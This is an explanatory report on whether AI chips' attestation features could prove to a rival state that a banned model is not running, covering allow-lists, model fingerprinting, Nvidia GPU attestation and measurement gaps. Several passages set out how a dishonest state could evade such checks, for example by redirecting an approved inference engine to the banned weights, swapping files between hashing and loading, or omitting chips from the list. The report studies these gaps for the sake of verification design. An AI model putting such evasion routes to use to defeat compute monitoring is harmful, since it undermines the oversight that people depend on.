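# Using hardware attestation to prove that AI chips are not running a given model

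## The problem and the hardware features involved

Hardware attestation lets a processor issue a signed report of the software it has loaded, so that others can check remotely what the machine is set up to run. Cloud companies use it to reassure their customers. AI governance researchers have asked whether states could also use it to show each other that they are keeping an agreement about AI.

Suppose two rival states agree that one of them will stop running a particular AI model, the *named model*. That state says it has switched the model off. It keeps its data centers because it has plenty of permitted work for their AI chips (processors for training or running AI models), and it keeps a stored copy of the model, perhaps because the agreement is temporary. Could the chips themselves help convince the other state that the model is off?

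*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls the state that must demonstrate its compliance the Prover and the state that assesses the evidence the Verifier. Here, the Prover owns the chips and the Verifier does not trust the Prover. If both states have promised not to run the model, each is both Prover and Verifier.

A state that gives up a missile can cut it to pieces in front of inspectors, but it is harder to show that a model is switched off and will stay off. Its owner can load the stored file back into the same chips, and a visitor in the room cannot see whether a chip is running the forbidden model or a permitted one. Ending public access to a model doesn't prove that it has stopped running either. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune (2026) reported.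 Customers could see that the service was gone, but not whether the company was still running either model internally. Most customers had no reason to care about this, but a rival state would.

The question became a practical one that summer. On July 28 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gave the number of signatories as 1,224 a day later. They were asking for the ability to slow down, and took no position on whether to use it yet; their reason was that no company or country wants to slow down alone. In September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a slower pace in three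 steps, the last of which is coordination with authoritarian governments, so far as the difficulty of verifying their compliance allows. (Amodei still opposes a general pause, and repeated this in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.)

That same month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the standard reply that the United States cannot pause because China would not, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). No chip can disprove this prediction in advance, but the argument would be much weaker if each country could check whether the other had stopped. So far the two governments have agreed only on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The think tank IFP has recommended that the United States also use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

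Engineers have begun to build some of the equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo's own pilot puts network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, so that a second party can repeat some of the computations and compare the results. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to defeat. The team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. None of this equipment is ready for use in a treaty. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, says that states agreeing to an AI pause now would probably have to switch off their data centers and monitor one another with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would let them turn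 the data centers back on, so attestation matters mainly to states that want to keep using their chips.

### What it takes to run a model

A trained model consists mainly of its *weights*, often a trillion or more numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. To answer a question, a program called an inference engine turns the text into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. Running a model this way is called *inference*, and keeping it ready to answer a stream of requests is called *serving* it.

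Large models do not fit on one chip. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 15 chips, or 8 if the owner compresses each weight to one byte. Each chip holds a slice of the model and passes its intermediate results to the others over fast links. An ordinary processor in each server loads the software and assigns work to the chips.

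A truthful report from a single chip describes only a fragment of a model. The weights are data that the inference engine loads, so the same engine can run the named model at one time and a permitted model at another. A report that identifies the program but not the weights therefore does not show the verifier which model ran.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A verifier can use a *hash* to refer to a secret 2-terabyte file without having it. A hash function *H* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of the file changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two parties can confirm that they mean exactly the same weights by comparing 32 bytes. However, comparing hashes does not detect a *derived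 copy*, a model that the prover makes from the named one by compression or a little further training, because its hash is unrelated to the original's.

A *digital signature* shows where a message came from. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. A chip's maker builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Without the certificate, we would know only that some key signed the hash (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The built-in key and the built-in code that uses it are the chip's *root of trust*, because the credibility of every statement the chip signs depends on them.

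A *commitment* lets the prover fix a fact now and reveal it later, or never. To commit to a document *x*, the prover picks a long random number *r* and publishes

*c* = *H*(*x*, *r*).

The string *c* reveals nothing useful about *x*. If *r* were left out of the hash, a verifier could guess likely documents and hash each one until it found a match. If the verifier later demands to see the document, the prover hands over *x* and *r*, and the verifier recomputes the hash. A prover that has since changed the document cannot produce *c* again.

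Suppose the prover commits every midnight to a list of the day's computing jobs. It cannot change Monday's list later, but it could have left a job off that list before committing to it. Another mechanism is therefore needed to ensure *completeness*, the property that the list includes everything the chips did.

### The four features

Proposals for using chips as witnesses draw mostly on four features, usually in combination.

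The first is the secure enclave, or *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. In a common design, the processor encrypts data before sending it to memory and keeps the key in registers that no software can reach, so the operator's system software handles only encrypted data. Early versions such as Intel's SGX protected a single application. Newer ones from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the AI chip and its link with the main processor. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organizers' account of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 verification researchers, describes current versions as typically impractical for large-scale work with the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. In a treaty, an enclave could hold the monitoring program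 where the prover could not read or alter it.

*Remote attestation* is a signed report on how a machine started. As the machine starts, each stage of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip combines the hashes into a *measurement*. The chip then signs the measurement and sends it to the verifier. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with an *allow-list*, the agreed set of models and programs that may run. The report contains no evidence about any other machine.

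Signed workload logs record what a machine runs over time. For each job, the machine logs the weights, the program, the chips, and the start and end times. It signs these entries and publishes commitments to them, and the verifier can later pick entries to examine. The resulting log is called the *workload record*.

Usage metering counts how much work a chip has done without identifying the work, so a meter reading alone cannot distinguish running the named model from running a weather forecast. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes one version, offline licensing, in which a chip needs a license to operate, uses it up as it computes, and slows down or stops when the license runs out. The metered total can be checked against the record. If the meters on a group of chips show 1,000 hours of work and the record accounts for 900, the prover must explain the other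 100.

### From the cloud to a treaty

Engineers designed most of these features for the usual commercial case, in which a customer rents a machine from a cloud company and worries that the company, or an intruder on its systems, will read the customer's data. The customer chose the software, so it knows what measurement to expect. The enclave keeps the cloud company out, and the attestation report confirms that the right program is running inside. Both parties want the arrangement to work, and a cloud company that cheated would put its business at risk.

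Under a treaty, the party being checked, called the prover, owns the machine. It writes the software, controls the building, has time to open the chips and can get help from an intelligence service. Even an honest prover has something to hide, since its permitted work may include military or commercial secrets. Enclaves are valued because outsiders cannot see into them, but this also makes them a good place to run a forbidden model unless the verifier can establish what went in.

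The statement to be proved also changes. A cloud customer wants to know that a certain program *is* running on a certain machine, and one valid report from that machine is enough, whatever other machines are doing. A treaty verifier wants to know that a certain model is *not* running on any machine the agreement covers. Even a thousand valid reports don't prove this if one covered machine hasn't reported, or if the model could have run between reports.

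An attestation report covers only what runs inside the enclave, so it can mislead even when the enclave works correctly. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal assistant program in an Amazon enclave and confirms by attestation that it is the right program. The program generates its answers by sending each prompt over the internet to Anthropic's Claude, which runs on computers outside the enclave. If the program used the model forbidden by the treaty instead of Claude, the machine could still produce a valid attestation report while serving as a front end for that model.

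Researchers disagree about how much of the commercial technology would still be useful for verifying a treaty between rivals. Gloria Z is hopeful because companies already have a business reason to fix many of the shortcomings, so governments could build on infrastructure that exists anyway. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing (the industry's name for work inside enclaves) is probably good enough to start with for commercial models, but warns that nobody designed it to withstand a great power and that relying on it against a determined one might be foolhardy. Harack's view seems the safer guide for such a treaty, because customers pay for protection against the attackers they fear, and they seldom fear that the chip's owner will take it apart in a laboratory.

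### How the idea developed

Amodo dates the field to a 2020 paper in which researchers from industry, universities and think tanks called for applying established methods from security, hardware and cryptography to claims about AI development. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, made the proposal closest to the present problem in 2023. He suggested that chips save occasional fingerprints of the weights they are training, which inspectors could later compare with the owner's account of the training run. His proposal was aimed at large-scale training, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so an inspector who samples a few of them has a fair chance of finding a trace. Serving a finished model can take far fewer chips, which makes it harder to detect by sampling. By the arithmetic above, two servers with eight H200s each could hold a trillion weights.

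The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. When it tightened the rules a year later, the Commerce Department asked for hardware-based solutions that could limit the training of powerful models, and raised the possibility of exempting chips that included them. Two reports in early 2024 made the case for governing AI through its hardware: *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, and *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. In a working paper that December, CNAS focused on smuggling and better-targeted export rules, but also mentioned checking compliance with international agreements. It acknowledged that commercial mechanisms are typically not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

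Under export controls, the country whose firms design the chips sets the terms, but a treaty needs evidence that both sides accept. Researchers began working on that problem in 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, found no consensus on whether hardware mechanisms could serve rival states. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. A month later, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. In one of their designs, the prover commits to data as it computes, and the two sides later check that data in a jointly supervised data center without exposing it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues made verification a key part of a proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent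 the premature development of superintelligence. By November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues were drawing on the two countries' past cooperation in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* to ask how far they could work together on verification.

Some of the newest technical work does not rely on trusting the chip. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a design in which the only components both sides must trust are analog parts simple enough to inspect. The assurance comes from network taps, repeated computation and physical monitoring. A companion post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, assumes that both the prover and the verifier have the best hackers in the world. Its standard is that any evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter.

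## Stating what must not run, and on which chips

Before any chip can supply evidence, the two states need a claim that the evidence could show to be true or false. "We have switched the model off" is too vague because it doesn't specify which chips, for how long, or what counts as running the model. A more precise claim might be, "From the start of March 1 to the end of May 31, no chip on the attached list took part in running model *M*, or any derived copy of it, for any purpose."

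### The terms of the claim

The list should give the serial number of every AI chip that the promise covers, including spares and chips still in their boxes, since a spare can also run a model. The claim covers only the chips on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared data centers as a separate task. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) also limits its negative claims to specified devices. It proposes sealing a monitoring processor in with each AI chip, so that owners could show, for example, that they have never used a particular set of these devices to train a model above some computing limit.

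The period needs an end as well as a start, because chips can provide evidence only about what has already happened. A standing promise not to run the model therefore becomes a series of claims, one for each week or month. Each period must start the moment the previous one ends, since a gap of a few hours every weekend would leave time to use the model.

"Running" is harder to define. Serving a model to the public clearly counts, though Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest owner may recognize a tester and rig the answers. Private uses should count too. Baker and colleagues give the examples of cyberattacks, disinformation and in-house research, which may well be what the rival fears most. A sample rule in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore requires approval even for systems a developer deploys only internally.

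The strictest reading forbids running even one test copy. Under a simple definition, any computation that puts an input through the model's weights counts as running it, while copying, encrypting or hashing the stored file does not. The prover can therefore maintain a backup without breaking the promise, but cannot use the model to generate training data for another model. A treaty could be more lenient and set a threshold for the whole fleet. Baker and colleagues' example of a "halt" bars only further development and large-scale deployment of a risky model, where "large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

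### How few chips one copy needs

A single copy is tiny by that standard. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 1,000 gigabytes. On chips with 192 gigabytes of memory, such as AMD's MI300X, the weights alone need 1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2 chips, so at least six. If the owner compresses the weights to 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes and fit on three chips.

The model also needs memory for intermediate results, which it stores for every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in the conversation so that it does not have to compute them again. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose design is public, has 126 layers, each of which stores 2 × 8 × 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to about 0.5 megabytes per token, or 66 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens. If a trillion-weight model needs the same amount, the 152 gigabytes left across six chips after loading the 8-bit weights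 are enough for two conversations of that length, and the 76 gigabytes left across three chips after loading the 4-bit weights are enough for one.

These are minimums for running at a normal speed. An owner who accepts slower output could use fewer chips by keeping some of the weights in the server's ordinary memory and fetching them as needed. A company serving millions of customers needs far more chips, but a small team could run a working copy on one common server with eight of them.

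This affects which kinds of evidence could support the strict claim. Baker and colleagues expect that power meters and similar sensors would miss a small deployment, because it would fall within the sensors' margin of error. They expect whistleblowers and interviews to do little better, because so few people need to know about the deployment. They think features built into the chips, or taps on the network cables between them, might catch it.

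### Copies that no longer match

Identifying *M* only by the hash of its weights would be much too narrow, because the prover has several ways to derive a copy that works nearly as well as the original but has a different hash.

Reordering is the easiest way to change a model's hash while keeping its abilities. A layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights. If the owner swaps two units and moves their weights with them, the network computes the same function, apart from possible rounding differences, but the file and its hash change. Compression stores each weight with fewer bits (*quantization*) or removes the weights that matter least (*pruning*). *Fine-tuning* trains the model a little further on new material. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that all of these can preserve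 a model's main abilities while hiding where it came from.

The agreement therefore has to cover derived copies and define them. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines them by ancestry. A model is derived from another if it was made by processing that model further, for instance by post-training or quantization, and independent if it was trained from scratch. A definition based on ability would better match the rival's concern, but it would also forbid an equally capable model that the prover had developed separately and was entitled to run.

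There is no natural point at which further training turns *M* into a different model. The result is plainly still *M* after a day, but after a year of training on far more data than *M*'s original training used, calling it the same model seems strained, even though the owner never started from scratch. The two states could agree to count every descendant of *M*, but the verifier would still need a way to recognize them.

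Researchers have built tests for this, mostly to help companies trace stolen models. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) puts 250 fixed questions to a model, records which tokens its late layers favor, and measures how far two models' choices overlap, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A model compressed to 8 bits scored 0.92 against its original. At 4 bits the score was 0.82 to 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the most similar pair of different models in the calibration pool. Fine-tuning was a bigger problem, because models fine-tuned from a shared base scored 0.39, lower than the 0.48 for models trained independently on identical data. A threshold low enough to catch the fine-tuned copies would also catch models that share no ancestor.

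Tang and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests that compare models' internal states. One existing method treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. After they corrected a statistical bias in the measure, every pair among seven models with no common ancestry scored between 0.61 and 0.80. One small Qwen model scored closer to a separately trained Qwen model than to its own fine-tuned version. Their alternative compares how the internal state changes from layer to layer, and it separated related from unrelated models much better, even after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, reordering and deliberate attempts to fool it. This is encouraging for companies trying to identify stolen models, but it is weaker support for a treaty, since a state could spend months privately altering a copy until it passed the agreed test.

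A harder case is *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up much of the teacher's skill without containing any of its weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. When Wu and colleagues tested their method on five of these students, it ranked each student's original Qwen or Llama model among its top two candidates. The method was built to find that original model, but a verifier enforcing a ban on R1 would need to identify R1 as the teacher.

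The negotiators have to decide whether a student counts as a derived copy. If students are exempt, the prover can distill *M* shortly before the shutdown and keep most of its capabilities. If any model exposed to *M*'s outputs counts, the ban may cover nearly every later model, because a popular model's writing spreads across the internet and into other models' training data. A rule against deliberately training on *M*'s outputs seems the most sensible, but the verifier would have to examine training records as well as finished weights to check it.

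### Listing what may run

A list of forbidden models is a *deny-list*. To show that it has kept to one, the prover has to prove an absence: nothing that ran was *M* in any disguise. An allow-list reverses the task. Let *D* be the set containing *M* and all its derived copies, and let *A* be the set of permitted models and programs. The prover now has to show two things:

1. Everything that ran on the listed chips during the period belongs to *A*.
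2. Nothing in *A* belongs to *D*.

If both are true, nothing in *D* ran, and the prover has established this negative claim through a positive one about everything that did run. Engineers already tend to phrase claims positively. One of Amodo's example claims is that the model on a set of chips is a specific one that has passed certain tests.

Checking hashes works with an allow-list because any disguised copy of *M* has a hash that is not on the list, so the verifier does not need to work out what the file is. With a deny-list, changing one bit of *M* is enough to get it past the check.

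The verifier must still decide whether a model descends from *M*, but only once per model, when the prover applies to add it to the list. The prover must show that it does not, the verifier can take its time, and the model stays off the list if doubt remains. This is easy to show if the prover published a commitment to the model's weights before anyone began training *M*, because the model then cannot be a copy or a student of *M*. For newer models, the prover could show a training history that starts from random weights.

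Each entry must specify more than the model's name. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that reproducing a model's outputs exactly requires, among other details, the type of chip and the exact weights in the number format that the chips use. The 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one model therefore need separate entries. Gloria Z warns that if the parties don't specify the order of the weights, or if they hash the weights before the software compresses them, someone may be able to build two models that behave very differently but share a hash, without breaking the hash function.

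Allow-lists of this kind already exist commercially. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

### Why not check each program's behavior?

No automatic checker can perfectly identify programs that behave like *M*. An allow-list is blunt, but the more convenient option of letting the prover run anything would rely on such a checker. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property.

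The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, is easy to adapt to this case. Suppose that a perfect checker existed for the property "answers questions as *M* does". Pick any program *x* and any input *w*, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs *x* on *w* and throws away the result.
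2. It answers the user's question with *M*.

The new program behaves like *M* if *x* finishes, and never answers if *x* runs forever. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore show whether *x* finishes on *w*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real data center has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. The theorem also allows checkers that work on many programs and fail on others. According to *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), no analysis of arbitrary programs can always reach an answer while catching every violation and clearing every compliant program.

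With an allow-list, the verifier approves only programs that it has examined and understood, and rejects all others, even harmless ones. Later, a computer only has to check whether a file's hash is on the list, which it can always do. If the prover submits code too tangled for the verifier to follow, the prover has to rewrite it more simply.

This works only if the approved programs are fixed. Since one inference engine can run many models, each entry on the approved list has to tie the program to particular weights and settings. General-purpose tools that run whatever code a user enters have to stay off the list.

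### Accuracy, adherence and completeness

Suppose the prover's workload record says that chips 1 to 8 ran permitted model *P* from 9:00 to 17:00 on April 4. Gloria Z divides the checking of such declarations into three tests:

- **Accuracy:** did those chips really run *P* during those hours, or did they run *M* while the prover wrote down *P*?
- **Adherence to the rules:** is *P*, in that exact version, on the allow-list?
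- **Completeness:** did the chips do anything that the record leaves out, such as running *M* at 18:00?

Baker and colleagues explain this division by noting that if every declared use complies with the rules and there are no undeclared uses, every use complies. They add that a cheater will target the check least likely to catch them, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Small violations of different kinds can also add up.

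With the allow-list, adherence can be checked by looking up a hash. The list doesn't help with the other two tests, and the claim that the chips are not running the model now depends on completeness.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) distinguishes measuring how much computing a chip did, classifying the type of work, and verifying details such as the properties of the model. Only the last can settle whether *M* is running, since *M* and a permitted model of similar size could use the same amount of computing for the same type of work. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a promising method for policing training, which checks, without revealing confidential information, that a data center's work has a structure that inference naturally has and large training runs cannot have. That method would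 not be enough here, because running *M* is also inference and could pass the check.

### What the prover gives up

Requiring software to be on an approved list makes the prover less flexible. AI companies often release new models and adjust their software, and every change to an approved program produces a new hash that is not on the list. If engineers find a security hole, they must either wait for a rival state to approve the fix or run unapproved software. The two sides could agree in advance on a fast procedure for emergencies, but a prover that wanted to cheat would likely try to exploit it.

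An allow-list hinders research more than routine service, because researchers may run new code dozens of times a day. It also complicates training, since every step produces weights that nobody has approved. The prover could apply the allow-list only to chips that serve finished models and accept closer supervision of the chips it uses for research. Gloria Z mentions a chip with one model's weights built permanently into its circuits. That would be about as strict as an allow-list can get, but the chip would be of little use once the model was out of date.

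How much secrecy the prover loses depends on how much the verifier needs to see before it approves an entry. Hashes conceal the weights, but the list and the record together could show how many models the prover has, how often it replaces them and how many chips each one occupies. The prover may also have to open its code and training history to some form of inspection. Amodo proposes letting outsiders check a few narrow claims while the weights and training data stay hidden. Gloria Z thinks weights may be safe to hide, because they are only numbers that the program works on, but is unsure whether a verifier could tell that the software is correct without seeing all of it.

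Military work is the hardest to include. A state may not want its rival to know that a military program exists, let alone to ask the rival's permission to run it, so it will be tempted to leave the program's chips off the list. If it left off even one eight-chip server, it could run *M* there.

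## Obtaining a signed report from each chip

An allow-list is useful only if the verifier can learn what each chip has loaded without relying on the prover's claims. Remote attestation is supposed to make this possible. Nvidia's data-center AI chips, or graphics processing units (GPUs), are a good example because Nvidia publishes much of the checking software and outsiders have probed the hardware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, reconstructed the procedure from Nvidia's driver code, its documentation and experiments on the chip.

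### How a GPU signs a report

Each Nvidia GPU leaves the factory with its own built-in secret key, the *device identity key*, and Nvidia's certificate for the matching public key.

When the GPU starts, a small processor inside it runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the signature on the next piece of *firmware* (the low-level software that operates the chip) and runs it only if the signature is valid. That firmware then checks the next piece in the same way. The GPU also mixes its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, the *attestation key*, which signs the reports. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, so a verifier can trace a report back to a particular chip.

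The exchange with the verifier then takes five steps:

1. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a random number that it has never used before. The GPU must include the nonce in its report, so the prover cannot answer with a report saved from last month.
2. The GPU gathers 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It adds the nonce and details that identify its firmware and driver versions, and signs everything with the attestation key.
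3. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key through the device identity key and two intermediate certificates to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised server could supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the report and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
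5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of the hashes it should expect for those versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

Nvidia's customers can run the checking program in a protected virtual machine on the same server as the GPU. A rival state would do better to collect the raw reports and check them on its own computers, but it would still depend on Nvidia. Even the local version of Intel's checking service, which no longer sends each report to Nvidia to be checked, gets the expected hashes and the status of the certificates from Nvidia. The verifier has to trust Nvidia to identify genuine firmware and to issue keys only to genuine chips.

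### Adding the host processor's report

The server's ordinary processor, called the *host*, runs the inference engine and the *driver*, the software that controls the GPU. In a protected setup, both run inside a *confidential virtual machine*, an enclave that covers a whole virtual machine. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The host measures this virtual machine and signs a report on it with its own key.

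Intel's processors keep part of this measurement in registers that change as the machine starts. Each time a component *x* loads, the processor replaces the current value *R* of a register with

*R*′ = *H*(*R*, *H*(*x*)).

Software can add to such a register but cannot restore an earlier value without restarting the virtual machine. The final value depends on which components loaded and in what order. A verifier with the list of components can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches.

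A valid report from a processor and a valid report from a GPU do not show that the two belong together. The prover could present an innocent virtual machine on one server along with the report of a GPU in another. To prevent this, the virtual machine can pass the verifier's nonce *n* to its GPUs, collect their reports *G*₁ to *G*₈, and compute

*d* = *H*(*n*, *G*₁, …, *G*₈, *K*),

where *K* is a public key that the virtual machine has just created. The host processor's report has a field for data of the virtual machine's choosing. The virtual machine puts *d* in this field, and the processor signs it together with the measurement. The verifier can then recompute *d* and confirm that this virtual machine presented these eight GPU reports in answer to this nonce. It still depends on the software in the virtual machine to have collected the reports from GPUs it was really using, so that software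 has to be on the allow-list too.

The combined result has no settled format yet. Kostal and colleagues (2026) drafted one in May, *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile*, for Intel virtual machines with one or more Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

Nvidia's checking software compares "driver" measurements, but the GPU doesn't directly measure the driver. A developer who had loaded a modified driver found that the check still passed, and asked why on Nvidia's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, its start-up firmware and the settings fixed in its hardware. The driver holds the secret keys that encrypt traffic between the host and the GPU, so a tampered driver could leak them. Only the host processor's report can show that the prover hasn't tampered with the driver.

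### Large models and whole racks

Each GPU signs a report only about itself, so a large model that runs on several GPUs needs a report from each one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, protects such a group. The GPUs encrypt their traffic with the host and over the fast links between them, so the weights stay protected as they move between the host and the GPUs and from one GPU to another.

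Some setups that Nvidia has tested are much more modest. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a server with eight RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell GPUs, in which each virtual machine gets only one GPU. Each GPU has 96 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what a trillion weights take up at one byte per weight.

The largest systems are racks in which dozens of GPUs exchange data through shared switches, so the switches need to produce signed reports too. In its GB200 racks, Nvidia gives components of the switch system their own signing keys, held either in the component itself or in a separate security chip. According to Nvidia's networking documentation, the newer NVLink 6 switch and several network cards can also sign reports on themselves. A page on the IETF standards body's wiki shows that Nvidia's public service for expected hashes covers network cards and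 switches as well as GPUs. A GPU's report can include its physical connections to the switches, which would help a verifier check that the reporting GPUs and switches are wired to each other.

Red Hat (2026) wrote in May that Nvidia's confidential computing ran on Hopper and Blackwell and would later run on the newer Rubin generation. Nvidia's monitoring service for data centers already attests Vera Rubin chips. The AViD organizers judged it typically impractical to protect the biggest models in enclaves, but checking the firmware on each chip is easier. A treaty verifier would also have to combine the reports from every processor, GPU, switch and network card in the rack and notice if one was missing.

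### What the reports measure

The reports cover different parts of the system:

| Source of the report | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Its identity, start-up firmware, firmware loaded by the driver and hardware settings | The driver, the inference engine and the weights |
| Host processor | The virtual machine's starting contents, plus whatever its software adds to the registers | Later changes that nothing records, and other virtual machines |
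| Switch or network card | Its identity and firmware | The data passing through it |

The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the 31 entries that Nvidia's software can output about each GPU after checking its report. Most concern certificates and the lists of expected hashes. Others give the chip's model and unique identifier, its firmware and driver versions, and whether secure start-up and debugging are on. None identifies a program, an AI model or a file of weights. A GPU's report therefore covers only firmware and settings, and would look the same whether the chip was about to run the named model or a permitted one.

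### Measuring the weights

To include the weights, the software in the confidential virtual machine has to measure them itself. A loading program can hash the weights, add the hash to one of the host processor's registers and only then copy the weights to the GPUs. The verifier can then look up the hash on the allow-list. Another method is to name the permitted weights in advance in a configuration file and put the file's hash in the start-up settings, which the processor measures. The first program to run then loads only those weights. Gloria Z describes a similar design by Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, in which the first program enforces the configuration file and also collects the GPUs' reports.

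Either method can fail if the loading program reads the file from disk once to hash it and again to load it, because the prover controls the disk and can swap in the named model between the two readings. The program should instead copy the weights into protected memory, hash that copy and send the same copy to the GPUs. If the file is too large to fit in memory at once, the program can check each block against a list of hashes as it reads the block.

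Hashing also takes time. If one processor core can hash 2 gigabytes per second, a 2-terabyte file takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Twenty cores that each hash a different part could finish in under a minute, if the storage can supply data that fast. The program would then hash the list of partial results to get a single value for the allow-list. This delay seems acceptable for a model that runs for days, but it would be a nuisance for a prover that moves models between servers every few minutes.

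Cloud customers often use attestation to control who can load a model. Nvidia describes a system in which the weights stay encrypted until the machine passes its checks, and then a separate service releases the key. This protects a model's developer against a data-center owner who might steal the model. Under the treaty, however, the developer and the data-center owner are on the same side. The prover already has an unencrypted copy of the named model, so it can load the model without a key.

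### What a valid report can miss

An inference engine usually receives the location of the weights in an instruction at startup. If the measurement covers the engine but not this instruction, the prover can make the approved engine load the named model without changing the report. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI processing system and, according to Gloria Z, heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities. A measurement can also omit feature flags, which switch parts of a program on or off, and environment variables, which are settings a program reads from the operating system. On Linux, for example, an environment variable can make a program load extra code before its own. Gloria Z thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for the whole approach to fail, because the attacker doesn't need to break any cryptography.

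The verifier can deal with much of this by approving only programs that have a fixed software image, include every relevant setting in the measurement, and accept no other instructions at start-up. It would need to understand the software well to know which settings are relevant, which would be difficult for an inference engine that a rival state is reluctant to show it.

Even a complete measurement describes only how the machine started. An approved program may be present without ever running, and an attacker who takes over the operating system can replace files or change settings afterwards. The usual defense is to remove features an attacker could use. Nvidia's template disables remote logins, removes the command line that would give an administrator full control, and blocks most internet access. But Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* makes the model provider responsible for securing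 the virtual machine's software. A commercial provider wants to do this well to protect its own model. In the treaty case, the provider is the prover and may prefer to leave a way in, so the verifier would have to review these protections itself.

The security of the running machine also depends on traffic that the GPU's report doesn't cover. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that the H100 encrypts the content of commands from the host but leaves some of the accompanying bookkeeping data exposed. An attacker who controls the server could alter this data to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The paper did not show that this would let anyone load a different model, and there are probably easier ways to do so. Even so, a clean start doesn't prove that the machine ran as intended afterwards.

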